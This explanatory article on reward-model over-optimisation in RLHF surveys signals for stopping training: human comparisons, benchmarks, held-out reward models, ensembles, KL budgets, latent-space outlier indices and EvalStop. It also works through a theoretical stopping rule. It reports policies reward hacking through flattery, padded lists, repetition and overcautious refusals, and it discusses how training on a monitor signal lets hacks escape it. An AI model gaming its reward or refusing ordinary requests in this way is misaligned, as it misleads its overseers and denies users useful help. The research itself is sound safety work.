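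Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained the reward model without new labels by giving more weight to existing comparisons whose responses the current policy was more likely to write. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 59.6% with ordinary PPO to 71.7%. Tuning β alone could not match the method's gold score at the same KL divergence, so the trade-off that looked fixed in Gao and colleagues' experiments can be improved.

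Much of the improvement did not depend on the corrected reward model. Changing only the starting point of the KL penalty raised the win rate to 67.5%. The researchers also flattened the weights so much that a pair of responses whose probability had fallen by a factor of e^100 would still count about 90% as much as before. These comparisons used a single random seed.

### Why a real run does not show its own curve

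All these curves plot true quality, which a real training run does not record. The proxy score keeps rising after true quality peaks. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so there is no obvious way to work out from its shape where the gold score began to fall.

Borrowing a and b from an earlier experiment is risky because the best KL divergence is so sensitive to them. Suppose the true values are a = 1 and b = 0.4, and a developer has the right a but a wrong estimate of b:

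| Estimated b | KL divergence at which the developer stops (nats per response) | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 91% |
| 0.4 (correct) | 20 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 106 | 38% |

Overestimating b by 25% loses 9% of the gain, while underestimating it by 25% loses 62%. A developer who is unsure of b should therefore assume that the reward model is worse than it looks. The constants also change with the optimisation method, so a limit found with best-of-n sampling is a poor guide to the limit for PPO.

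Recent work has applied the gold-reward design to rubric-based training, in which a language model scores responses against a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the true reward cannot be observed in practice, so researchers again need a substitute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which must agree that a response meets a criterion. Each model agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but the researchers do not treat the panel's verdict as the truth.

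An imperfect judge can still reveal a decline in the policy's quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. It points out that a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it cannot make the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. This argument does not cover a bias that varies with the policy's style, which does change during training.

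Gold reward models have a similar limitation because they are built much like the proxies. The two may share errors that people would notice, so true quality could peak earlier than the gold score suggests. Gao and colleagues add that even a gold model that agreed perfectly with human labels would not fully measure true quality, because people sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted. Without a gold reward, developers have to estimate the peak from other measurements, such as new human ratings or the reward model's own uncertainty.

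## Which signals show that the reward is being over-optimised?

A real training run has no gold reward, so developers need a *stopping signal*, a measurement that they watch but do not train on. Every such signal has errors of its own, and they do the most harm where they overlap with the reward model's errors. It helps to split the proxy reward accordingly:

proxy reward = true quality + shared error + private error

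Shared error is the part of the reward model's error that the signal also contains, and private error is the rest. Suppose that over a few hundred steps true quality falls by 0.5 points, while shared error rises by 0.8 and private error by 1.0, so the proxy reward rises by 1.3. A signal with no shared error would fall by 0.5, but one that contains the shared error would rise by 0.3, and the run would still appear to be improving.

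### Human comparisons and benchmark scores

Developers can check for over-optimisation by asking people to judge the model again. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saved copies of Anthropic's assistant at several points in training and had crowdworkers compare them. They converted the choices into Elo scores, where the difference between two copies' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. The assistant improved a great deal, but by less than the reward model had predicted.

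Having people compare each checkpoint's answers with the reference model's is considered the rigorous way to check a run, but it is slow and expensive. If one checkpoint wins 60% of 400 comparisons and a later one wins 55% of another 400, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 percentage points, so chance could easily create or hide a drop of that size. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes about 780 judgements per checkpoint, or 15,600 for a run with 20 checkpoints. People also miss some faults when they see one answer at a time, as users in trials did with the flattering GPT-4o update.

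Benchmarks take less effort to use because a program can score them at every checkpoint. *EvalStop* (2026) adds this scoring to the software that schedules jobs on a shared training platform, and stops a run when its scores indicate over-optimisation. In a simulation that mixed healthy runs with reward-hacking ones, 98% of the runs it stopped were reward-hacking, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs. It also cut wasted computing by 22% on workloads with a lot of RLHF. Stopping every run at a fixed point, or whenever the loss levelled off, saved a similar amount of computing but either raised far more false alarms or caught only half as many reward-hacking runs.

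The 98% depends on how common hacking is. If a detector catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly stops 1.5% of good ones, 98% of its alarms are correct when half of all runs are bad, but only 76% are correct when one run in twenty is bad. *EvalStop* has also not yet used traces from real training, where benchmark scores may be noisier. A model can become more flattering or long-winded without losing any of the skills a benchmark tests, so benchmark scores may not show the change.

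### A reward model trained on held-out comparisons

Bai and colleagues also tried a less resource-intensive check, modelled on the train-test split in ordinary machine learning. They split their human comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained the policy against one, the training reward model, and used the other, the test reward model, only to score the policy's responses.

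The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training reward model gave a higher average score, and the gap grew. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. To repeat the check, a developer should measure how much each score has risen since the start of training, because the absolute level of a Bradley-Terry score has no meaning.

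A fall in the test reward model's score is a much better reason to stop than a growing gap between the training and test scores, because the gap can grow while quality is still improving. In the earlier example where half of the variance in the proxy score was noise, the score from a test reward model with independent noise would rise only half as fast as the training score, so a gap would open from the start of the run.

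The opposite mistake, in which both scores rise while quality falls, is more dangerous. It can happen when both reward models make the same error, and Bai and colleagues warn that their results are inconclusive for this reason. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found evidence that such shared errors are common. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences. This gave them 25 reward models of each size for each task.

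The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. They differed much more when choosing the best of 16 new responses. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked the winner tended to overrate it, while models from other pretraining runs gave it clearly lower scores.

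Bai and colleagues' two reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the gap between the models' scores may understate reward hacking. They tested this on their own policies, evaluating each with a larger reward model fitted to the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences. The results supported their argument, as PaLM 2's evaluations showed more reward hacking during RLHF. A developer who wants to detect over-optimisation with a held-out reward model should therefore build it on a different base model, and preferably train it on comparisons from different raters.

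Holding out comparisons also leaves less data for the training reward model, which makes that model easier to exploit. One check that needs no extra data is whether the policy's scores have moved outside the range of scores on the reward model's own comparison data. In one of Bai and colleagues' early runs, scores on prompts about harm had moved into the upper tail of that range, while scores on requests for help were still well inside it. They concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Policies from that stage of the project would recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Averaging the scores over all prompts would have hidden the difference between the two trends.

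### Disagreement within an ensemble

Several reward models can also provide an estimate of uncertainty. If k models give a response the scores r₁ to r_k, with mean m, their disagreement is the variance

((r₁ − m)² + … + (r_k − m)²) / k

Scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 from five reward models have a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.004. Scores of 4, 1, 1, 2 and 2 have the same mean but a variance of 1.2, because one model scores the response far higher than the others do. A policy that had learned to exploit that one model would produce many responses like this.

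Reward-model scores have no fixed zero point, so two models can make the same prediction for every comparison and still give different scores, which can look like disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a training term that pushes the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to judge the results. They mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. One of their methods subtracted a multiple of the variance of the five scores from their mean, and another used the lowest score. With best-of-n sampling, neither method led to over-optimisation. With PPO, both methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated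 it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which clearly lowered the final gold score.

These results show that disagreement contains useful information about errors, but because the policy was training on it, they are only indirect evidence that disagreement can warn of over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues came closer to testing this use. They sampled responses every 2,000 steps of RLHF on a summarisation task and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models from different pretraining runs.

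Eisenstein and colleagues also found several kinds of reward hacking that an ensemble of reward models failed to stop because all its members scored them highly. In a model trained to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls between familiar responses, but they disagree too little about responses far from their training data, where they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that other ways of estimating uncertainty, such as scoring a response repeatedly with random parts of one network switched off, have the same weakness.

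Disagreement measures only the private error in the earlier formula. High disagreement is a good reason to look at the responses. When disagreement is low, the scores may be right, or every member may be wrong in the same way.

### A KL budget

A developer can decide in advance to stop training once the policy's KL divergence from the reference model reaches a certain number of nats. To estimate the divergence, the developer subtracts each sampled response's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy, then averages the differences. A program that applies a KL penalty already has these log-probabilities, so it can track the divergence at every step with almost no extra computation.

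Choosing the budget is much harder because the best KL divergence varies widely between reward models and training methods. Longer responses also tend to have a higher KL divergence, so a budget that suits short summaries may be too tight for essays.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) stresses that KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not whether it has improved. In the birthday-greeting example, a KL budget of 1 nat would have ruled out the policy that wrote one good greeting and allowed the one that wrote only gushing greetings.

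Bai and colleagues found that the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, which could make KL divergence more informative. Their explanation is that a small change to the policy increases the reward in proportion to its size, but increases the KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size. If a run gains one point of reward by 9 nats, it should gain two by 36 nats and three by 81.

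They hoped that making training more predictable in this way would help detect unexpected behaviour, but they did not test whether it does. A sudden jump above the line would be worth investigating. Staying on the line is only weak evidence against over-optimisation, because the line describes the proxy reward and not true quality.

### InfoRM and its index

Some newer signals use the numbers inside a model instead of its final score. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduces a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, typically 128, and computes the score from that list alone. Training penalises the model for keeping information in the list that does not help predict human preferences. The list gives each response a position in a 128-dimensional space, called the latent space.

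They compared the positions of responses from before and after RLHF, and had GPT-4 label the over-optimised ones. Ordinary responses from the trained policy stayed near those of the supervised model, while most of the over-optimised ones lay far outside. Their Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures this in three steps:

1. Sort the policy's responses into clusters by position, and find the centre of each cluster.
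2. Measure the distance from each centre to the nearest response from the supervised model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

Take 100 responses that form three clusters, one of which has moved away from ordinary text:

| Cluster | Responses | Distance to nearest supervised response | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
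| Ordinary refusals | 30 | 0.3 | 9 |
| Repetitive answers | 20 | 5.0 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | | 119 |

The early-stopping test divides the size of the latest change in the index by the average size of all earlier changes, and stops the run if this ratio exceeds 10. Suppose the first four readings were 20, 22, 21 and 24. The changes between them had sizes 2, 1 and 3, which average 2. If the next reading is 119, the change is 95 and the ratio is 47.5, so training stops.

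In a real run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Similar jumps coincided with the appearance of outliers on all 16 datasets that Miao and colleagues checked. These runs did not train the policy against InfoRM, so a developer can train with an existing reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor. The positions inside an ordinary reward model are not suitable for monitoring, because outliers there are often harmless.

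Miao and colleagues present the stopping rule as an algorithm but do not compare stopped and unstopped runs. The rule is well suited to the abrupt jumps they observed but could miss gradual increases. If each change in the index were twice the previous one, the ratio would not exceed 10 until the eleventh change, when the index would have risen by 2,047 times the first change. Their pseudocode also appears to treat all the responses that fit no cluster as one extra cluster. If these responses lie in opposite directions, their centre may be close to ordinary text, in which case the index would miss them.

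The labels limit what the evidence covers, because the instructions to GPT-4 listed only three faults: heavy repetition, needless refusals and straying from the question. Flattery and confident mistakes were not listed, so it is unclear whether they would show up as outliers. Miao and colleagues also acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay and that each reading needs new responses to a set of test prompts.

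### Measuring outliers one response at a time

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces the clusters with a statistical test of each response. The test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response is from the centre of the supervised model's responses, relative to their spread. If those responses have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a response one unit from the centre is half a standard deviation away in the first direction and ten in the second.

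The new signal, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), is the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01. To calculate it, the program finds each response's position, computes its squared distance and converts that distance to a p-value. In two dimensions, a response would count as an outlier if its squared distance exceeded 9.21. About 1% of ordinary responses should exceed this threshold by chance, so a healthy MOP is roughly 1%. CSI has no such baseline, and it doubles if someone samples twice as many responses.

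In training runs with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, MOP stayed low at first, then rose sharply as outliers appeared. In tests on 15 datasets, the Mahalanobis distance separated responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking from normal ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily when measured by ordinary straight-line distance, which CSI uses.

MOP and CSI both treat distance from the supervised model's responses as a sign of over-optimisation. They could therefore miss a reward hack that looks like ordinary text, such as slightly excessive praise, and might wrongly flag a real improvement in style.

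### Energy loss and other internal signals

The energy loss that Miao and colleagues studied is computed from the policy itself and needs no special reward model. For each token, it is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering the final layer minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it. If the numbers (3, −2, 1) enter and (2, −1, 1) leave, the energy loss is 6 − 4, or 2. The signal is the average energy loss over all the tokens in a response.

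The evidence linking energy loss to reward hacking comes from GPT-4 labels, and people agreed with more than 95% of them. The pattern was more consistent in the final layer than in earlier layers. But energy loss also rises during healthy training, so developers must decide how much is excessive, and the paper gives no general threshold.

The theory does not provide one either. Up to a certain point, a higher energy loss lowers an upper limit on how much a response can depend on the prompt, which fits with reward hacks that ignore the question. Beyond that point the limit rises again, and Miao and colleagues leave open what happens there.

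*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) takes the more direct approach of using a model's internal activity to estimate the probability that it is reward hacking. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data with varying proportions of reward-hacking examples. The monitor's average estimate rose with the proportion, but levelled off early for Qwen2.5. They also scored its predictions against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers using F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for models trained on some hacking data.

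These models had learned to hack from examples, so the experiment does not show how early the monitor would react in a preference-training run, where the policy finds exploits on its own. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes two other kinds of detector. Evaluator Stress Tests make controlled changes to the policy's outputs during training, and Adversarial Reward Auditing trains a separate network to examine the reward model's internal representation of each response.

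### Surface symptoms

The easiest signals to measure are counts of visible features of the text. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the policy's outputs with a baseline of both preferred and rejected responses from the human data. Lists were equally common in the preferred and rejected responses, so the data gave little sign that people wanted them in half of all answers.

In summarisation, RLHF doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text they copied from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference far beyond anything in the comparisons. Summaries from a policy trained for factual accuracy instead became shorter and left out more of the numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong.

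Over-optimisation can raise or lower a symptom, so a developer should watch for unusual changes in both directions. Entropy, for example, rose in Çağatan and Akgün's over-optimised summarisation runs, but it is close to zero in a policy that has learned to repeat one high-scoring sentence. Entropy also normally falls in healthy training, so a sudden change is more informative than a low value.

Each count tracks only a habit that someone thought to measure. OpenAI could have spotted the rise in mentions of goblins with a word count, but it had no reason to look for them. Miao and colleagues found that a length penalty made PPO more stable but did not prevent a late decline in quality, partly because length does not capture excessive caution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* compares dealing with such habits one by one to whack-a-mole.

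A language model that reads samples from the training run could detect habits that nobody had listed in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this on six runs of rubric-based training, where the reward does not come from a model fitted to preferences. The detectors received the prompts, responses, criteria and visible scores from each stage of training and had to identify when reward hacking began.

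Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, often recognised that a run contained reward hacking but was unreliable about when it began. Sometimes it reacted too early, to superficial features, and sometimes only after the policy was using the shortcut almost everywhere. RHDA, a purpose-built system, came closest to the true onset. Timing matters for early stopping because a detector that flags the hacking a thousand steps late may leave the developer with no good checkpoint to return to, unless they saved earlier ones.

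### Watching a signal and training on it

A useful signal of over-optimisation can also be added to the reward, which often improves the policy. Coste and colleagues added ensemble disagreement, and Miao and colleagues added energy loss and the Mahalanobis distance. In one test with Llama 2 on prompts about harm, GPT-4 rated the model trained with a penalty on Mahalanobis distance better in 39% of comparisons and the same model trained without it better in 16%. The rest were ties.

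However, including the signal in the reward makes it much less useful as a warning of over-optimisation. Every update then favours responses that score well on the signal, whether or not they are better. Responses that the signal correctly penalises become rarer, while those that exploit its errors remain or spread. For example, penalising disagreement within an ensemble removes the hacks that only some members score highly, but leaves those that all of them score highly. Low disagreement at the end of such a run is a result of the training and is only weak evidence of quality. Developers who train on a signal therefore need to monitor a different one.

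If developers only monitor a signal and don't train on it, no update directly rewards the policy for improving it. The signal can still become less accurate as training moves the policy towards unfamiliar text, or as the policy learns to exploit an error that the signal shares with the reward model. But there is no particular reason for the signal's other errors to increasingly favour the policy, so it should stay informative for longer than a signal used in training.

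Choosing checkpoints by a signal puts some optimisation pressure on that signal. Suppose a run has 20 equally good checkpoints and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of the 20 readings will be about 1.87 standard deviations too high on average, so the chosen checkpoint will look about 3.7 points better than it is. If the developer makes ten such runs and picks the best of all 200 checkpoints, the average overestimate rises to about 5.5 points. Neighbouring checkpoints usually share some of their errors, which makes the real effect smaller.

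Choosing a checkpoint by its signal is best-of-n sampling applied to checkpoints instead of responses. It applies far less optimisation pressure than training, because picking one of 20 checkpoints is a single choice, whereas a training run makes thousands of updates. But the pressure accumulates if a team keeps adjusting its reward model, learning rate and KL penalty until the signal looks good. Miao and colleagues recommend both CSI and MOP for tuning settings as well as for early stopping, but a signal used for both purposes will probably become less reliable. New human comparisons, on prompts not used in any of these choices, give a fairer estimate of the final checkpoint's quality.

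The delays in the table apply when a developer takes readings regularly. The developer chooses separately how many bad readings to wait for before stopping training.

| Signal | Cost | Delay | Known blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human comparisons | High: hundreds of judgements per checkpoint | Often days | Faults that raters miss or like, and rare harms |
| Benchmark scores | Moderate: a set of test answers per checkpoint | Minutes to hours | Anything the benchmark does not test, such as flattery |
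| Held-out reward model | A second reward model, and less data for the first | Very short | Errors that both reward models share |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several reward models that score every response | Very short | Errors that all members share |
| KL budget | Almost none | None | Whether the policy has changed for better or worse |
| CSI or MOP | An InfoRM reward model and fresh test responses | Some lag after the hacking starts | Hacks that resemble ordinary responses |
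| Energy loss | Low: access to the policy's final layer | Short, but with no standard threshold | Hacks that still depend closely on the prompt |
| Surface symptoms | Almost none | Short for habits already on the list | Habits that nobody thought to count |

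## How is a stopping rule set, and what can it guarantee?

A stopping rule sets in advance which readings will end a training run. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that one such rule never lets true reward fall if the developer can put a limit on how wrong the proxy reward is. *EvalStop* uses a simpler rule that has no such proof, ending a run after benchmark scores fall twice in a row. When the reward has several parts, developers can hold each part at a target instead of ending the run.

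### Policies as points in a shape

Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-faced shape like a cube or pyramid but usually with many more dimensions. Each corner is a policy that always takes the same action in a given situation. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so each reward function has one direction in which reward rises fastest.

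The angle θ between the directions of the proxy and true rewards measures how wrong the proxy is. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically. At 90° a step straight along the proxy's direction leaves the true reward unchanged.

If a language model has only three possible responses to a single prompt, the polytope is a triangle. Its corners are the policies that always give A, always give B or always give C, and its centre is the policy that gives each a third of the time. Say the responses have these scores:

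| Response | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | −5 | −5 |

Both rewards score C low, but the proxy ranks A and B in the wrong order. Each column averages zero, so the cosine of θ is the sum of the products of the paired scores divided by the product of the two columns' lengths, where a column's length is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. Both lengths are 6.48, so the cosine is 33/42 and θ is about 38°.

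Training starts at the centre and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which shifts probability from C mostly to A, with a little going to B. When C's probability reaches zero, the policy is on an edge of the triangle, with A at 60% and B at 40%. The proxy reward has risen from 0 to 2.8 and the true reward from 0 to 2.2. The only way to raise the proxy further is to move along the edge, shifting probability from B to A. At the corner, where A has all the probability, the proxy reward is 4.0, but the true reward has fallen to 1.0.

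Karwowski and colleagues attribute over-optimisation in general to the turns that training makes at the edges of the polytope. Away from the edges, a step along the proxy's direction always raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. At an edge, training has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. A larger polytope has many edges, and each turn takes training further from the proxy's original direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall the longer training continues. A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so it would turn gradually as it neared an edge.

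### The rule and its proof

The rule compares the proxy reward gained in each step with the distance the step covers, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in the coordinates. The developer keeps the current policy, and does not take the next step, as soon as that step would give

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × |R|

where |R| is the length of the proxy's column of scores.

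In the proof, a step at an angle α to the proxy's direction raises the proxy reward by cos α × |R| per unit of distance. The true reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's, so it makes an angle of at most α + θ with the step. The true reward can fall only if that angle is more than 90°, which requires cos α to be less than sin θ. The rule stops training when cos α drops that low, so no reward within θ of the proxy can fall while training continues.

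In the triangle, the threshold is 0.62 × 6.48 = 4.0. The move from the centre to the edge gains 2.8 over a distance of 0.43, which is 6.5 per unit. The move along the edge would gain 1.2 over a distance of 0.57, which is 2.1 per unit and below the threshold, so training stops at the edge with a true reward of 2.2. The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality reversed, so an implementation copied from it would stop training before the first step.

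Karwowski and colleagues also prove that if the gain per unit of distance never rises during training, no other policy along the training path has a better worst case across all the rewards within θ than the one at the stopping point. This condition holds when each step follows the steepest available direction. If the gain per unit of distance rises and falls, the rule may stop at a worse point, but the true reward still cannot fall.

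Because the rule guards against the worst case, it can stop training too early. Another possible true reward lies 38° from the proxy on the opposite side, with scores of about 5.3 for A, −2.4 for B and −2.9 for C. Under this reward, the policy also scores 2.2 at the edge, but it would score 5.3 at the corner. The proxy reward is the same in both cases, so the rule stops training at the edge in both. In the second case, this loses 58% of the gain that training to the corner would have brought.

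The guarantee also provides little information about how good the final policy will be. Another result in the paper limits how far the policy's true reward can fall below the best possible. For the original scores in the triangle, that limit is 7.0 points, but the actual shortfall at the edge is 1.8, and even the untrained policy falls only 4.0 points short.

### What the rule gave up in tests

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, including grids to cross, cliffs to avoid and random networks of up to 512 states. They made each proxy reward by blending the true reward with an unrelated one, and recorded 30,400 results.

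In half of the tests, they optimized the proxy harder by weakening an entropy bonus. Doing the same in the triangle shows why a bonus can partly replace early stopping. Lowering the bonus's weight τ from 10 to 3 raises the true reward at the optimum from 0.90 to 1.57, but lowering it further to zero reduces the reward to 1.0.

True reward fell with over-training in 19.3% of the runs, and the stopping rule prevented every one of these falls. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of problem. The average loss was smallest in the random networks and largest in the cliffs. Losses varied widely between runs, with a median of only about 0.1% in the random networks but more than 70% in a quarter of the cliff runs. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small. It was negative in some runs because stopping had avoided a large fall.

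In the four-fifths of runs where true reward would never have fallen, stopping early could lower the final true reward but not raise it. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers chose their problems and blended their proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often language models over-optimise. More generally, they found that true reward tends to peak earlier and fall further when the proxy is less accurate. The number of situations in the problem made no clear difference.

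### Where the bound on θ comes from

The rule needs an upper limit on θ. If the limit is higher than necessary, training may stop too early, but the true reward still cannot fall. If the limit is lower than the real angle, the rule no longer guarantees this, and in the worst case the outcome is as bad as with no stopping rule. For example, a developer who assumed 15° in the triangle would set the threshold at 1.7, but the move along the edge gains 2.1 per unit, so training would continue to the corner.

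Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind the reward model, or from expert judgements of true quality. The stopping rule also requires the policy's coordinates, which developers can estimate by sampling, though the estimates may be noisy and take a lot of computation. Even in their small problems, the researchers approximated the training path, because the number of policies at the corners grows exponentially with the number of situations. For a language model, every possible unfinished text is a separate situation.

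The researchers introduced their results in a blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In the comments, John Wentworth objected that the serious failures are not errors of approximation. He gave the example of a British reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes, so the number of dead snakes no longer even roughly measured what the British wanted. One of the researchers replied that θ gives equal weight to every situation and action, including rare ones, so two rewards can seem close in ordinary use and still be far apart by this measure. The researcher also accepted that many quantities in the rule are hard to estimate. Another commenter doubted that reinforcement learning on language models moves through the polytope in anything like the way the theory assumes.

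Wentworth's objection is serious for learned preferences. A developer could measure a small θ on ordinary responses, but that angle would not be a valid limit for the strange text that training may reach. Measuring θ over all possible strings would weight nonsense most heavily, where a reward model is least reliable, and the angle might be close to 90°. At 80° the threshold is 98.5% of |R|, so training would have to stop at almost the first turn. For language models, the theory is currently more useful for explaining over-optimisation than for choosing a checkpoint.

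The stopping rule may be of more practical use for deciding when to collect more human judgements. At the edge of the triangle, the developer needs to know only whether people prefer A or B. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a procedure will eventually reach the best policy, with no fall in true reward along the way, if it pauses to improve its estimate of that reward whenever a fall becomes possible. The proof assumes that the error in the estimate shrinks towards zero, which collecting human ratings does not guarantee.

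### Stopping after repeated falls

The rule in *EvalStop* needs only a series of benchmark scores. After each evaluation, the program compares the new score with the previous one. It adds one to a count if the score has fallen and resets the count to zero otherwise. When the count reaches k, the rule's *patience* (2 by default for RLHF), the program ends the run, frees its processors for other jobs and keeps the best checkpoint.

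Stopping late wastes compute but does not lower the final model's quality, because the program keeps the best checkpoint, if the benchmark ranks the checkpoints correctly. Stopping a healthy run is worse for quality because the developer loses any further improvement.

Its results come from a simulation of 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the benchmark score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it kept rising, apart from random noise. The table compares the rule with fixed-point and loss-based alternatives.

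| Rule | Stops that were correct | Over-optimised runs caught | Healthy jobs stopped | Planned computing saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop halfway through | 57% | 100% | 64.5% | 46.5% |
| Stop at 65% | 57% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Stop when the loss levels off | 57% | 38% | 24.7% | 3.2% |
| *EvalStop*, k = 2 | 98% | 99% | 1.5% | 9.9% |

The fixed rules save the most computing, but they catch every over-optimised run only because they stop every RLHF run. The paper describes the 64.5% as a share of healthy RLHF runs, but that cannot be right because the rules stop all of them. The figure makes sense if it also counts the platform's other jobs, which the rules don't stop. If so, *EvalStop* ended about 2% of healthy RLHF runs instead of 1.5%, which is still very few.

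The simulation's assumptions explain much of this result. The designers made the training loss level off at the same stage in healthy and over-optimised runs, so a rule based on the loss could not distinguish them. They also made every healthy run improve on the benchmark until the end and every over-optimised run lose between 0.1 and 0.3, a difference that is easy to detect. When they increased the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 0.12, the share of over-optimised runs caught fell from 100% to 70%, and the share of correct stops fell from 100% to 81%.

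DPO runs in the simulation never declined, but in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, DPO with a small β often did best within the first quarter of a pass through the data. The simulated platform evaluated DPO jobs every 20% of the run, so a real run like theirs might have only one checkpoint saved before its peak.

### Patience and evaluation frequency

A larger patience k makes the rule less likely to stop a job because of noise, but it also delays stopping. The program stopped 127 of the 200 jobs with k = 1, 93 with k = 2, 57 with k = 3 and only two with k = 4. Computing done after a job's peak made up 19% of the total with k = 1, 27% with k = 2 and 33% with k = 3, compared with 34.5% without a stopping rule.

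The steep drop in stops follows from the evaluation schedule. The program evaluated RLHF runs every 15% of training, and a run stops roughly k intervals after its peak. If a run peaks at 65%, the readings at 75% and 90% are the first two falls, so k = 2 stops it with only a tenth of the run left, which is too little time for the four falls that k = 4 requires.

A developer who evaluates more often can stop a run sooner with the same patience. At k = 2, evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%. The average job also finished 23% sooner with evaluations every 5%, even though the simulation counted the processor time that evaluations used.

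More readings also give noise more chances to trigger the rule. Take a run whose quality has levelled off, so that the scores differ only by independent noise. All orders of the scores are then equally likely, and the chance that any given k + 1 readings are in falling order is 1 / (k + 1)!, or one in six for k = 2. The chance that the rule stops the run at some point is much higher:

| Patience k | Run with 6 readings | Run with 20 readings |
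|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 52% | 97% |
| 3 | 11% | 47% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 11% |

Stopping a run on a plateau does harm only if the run would have improved later. Some runs do pause before improving further, and others improve so slowly that noise hides the trend. A developer who moves from 6 evaluations to 20 should therefore raise k. With k = 4 and evaluations every 5% of the run, the rule acts about 20% of the run after the peak. This is sooner than with k = 2 and evaluations every 15%, and the rule is much less likely to stop a run that has merely levelled off.

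Comparing each score only with the previous one can also miss a clear decline. If the scores are 70, 66, 67, 63, 64 and 60, a small recovery follows each of the first two falls, so the count never reaches 2. A rule that compared each score with the best so far would stop at the third reading, but it would also raise more false alarms, because a single lucky score would make the next few look bad. The researchers suggest replacing the fixed k with a statistical test that accounts for uncertainty in the scores.

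### Holding a combined reward at its targets

A single stopping point works poorly when a reward has several parts. Bai and colleagues, for instance, found they had over-optimised for harmlessness while helpfulness could still improve. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) find a threshold for each part and train the policy to reach all the thresholds and stay there.

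They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. They used two rewards, neither of which came from human comparisons. One, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of the original, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. To measure true quality, they used an average of six other automatic measures, chosen because over-optimisation showed up in them, but they did not intend this average to represent human preferences.

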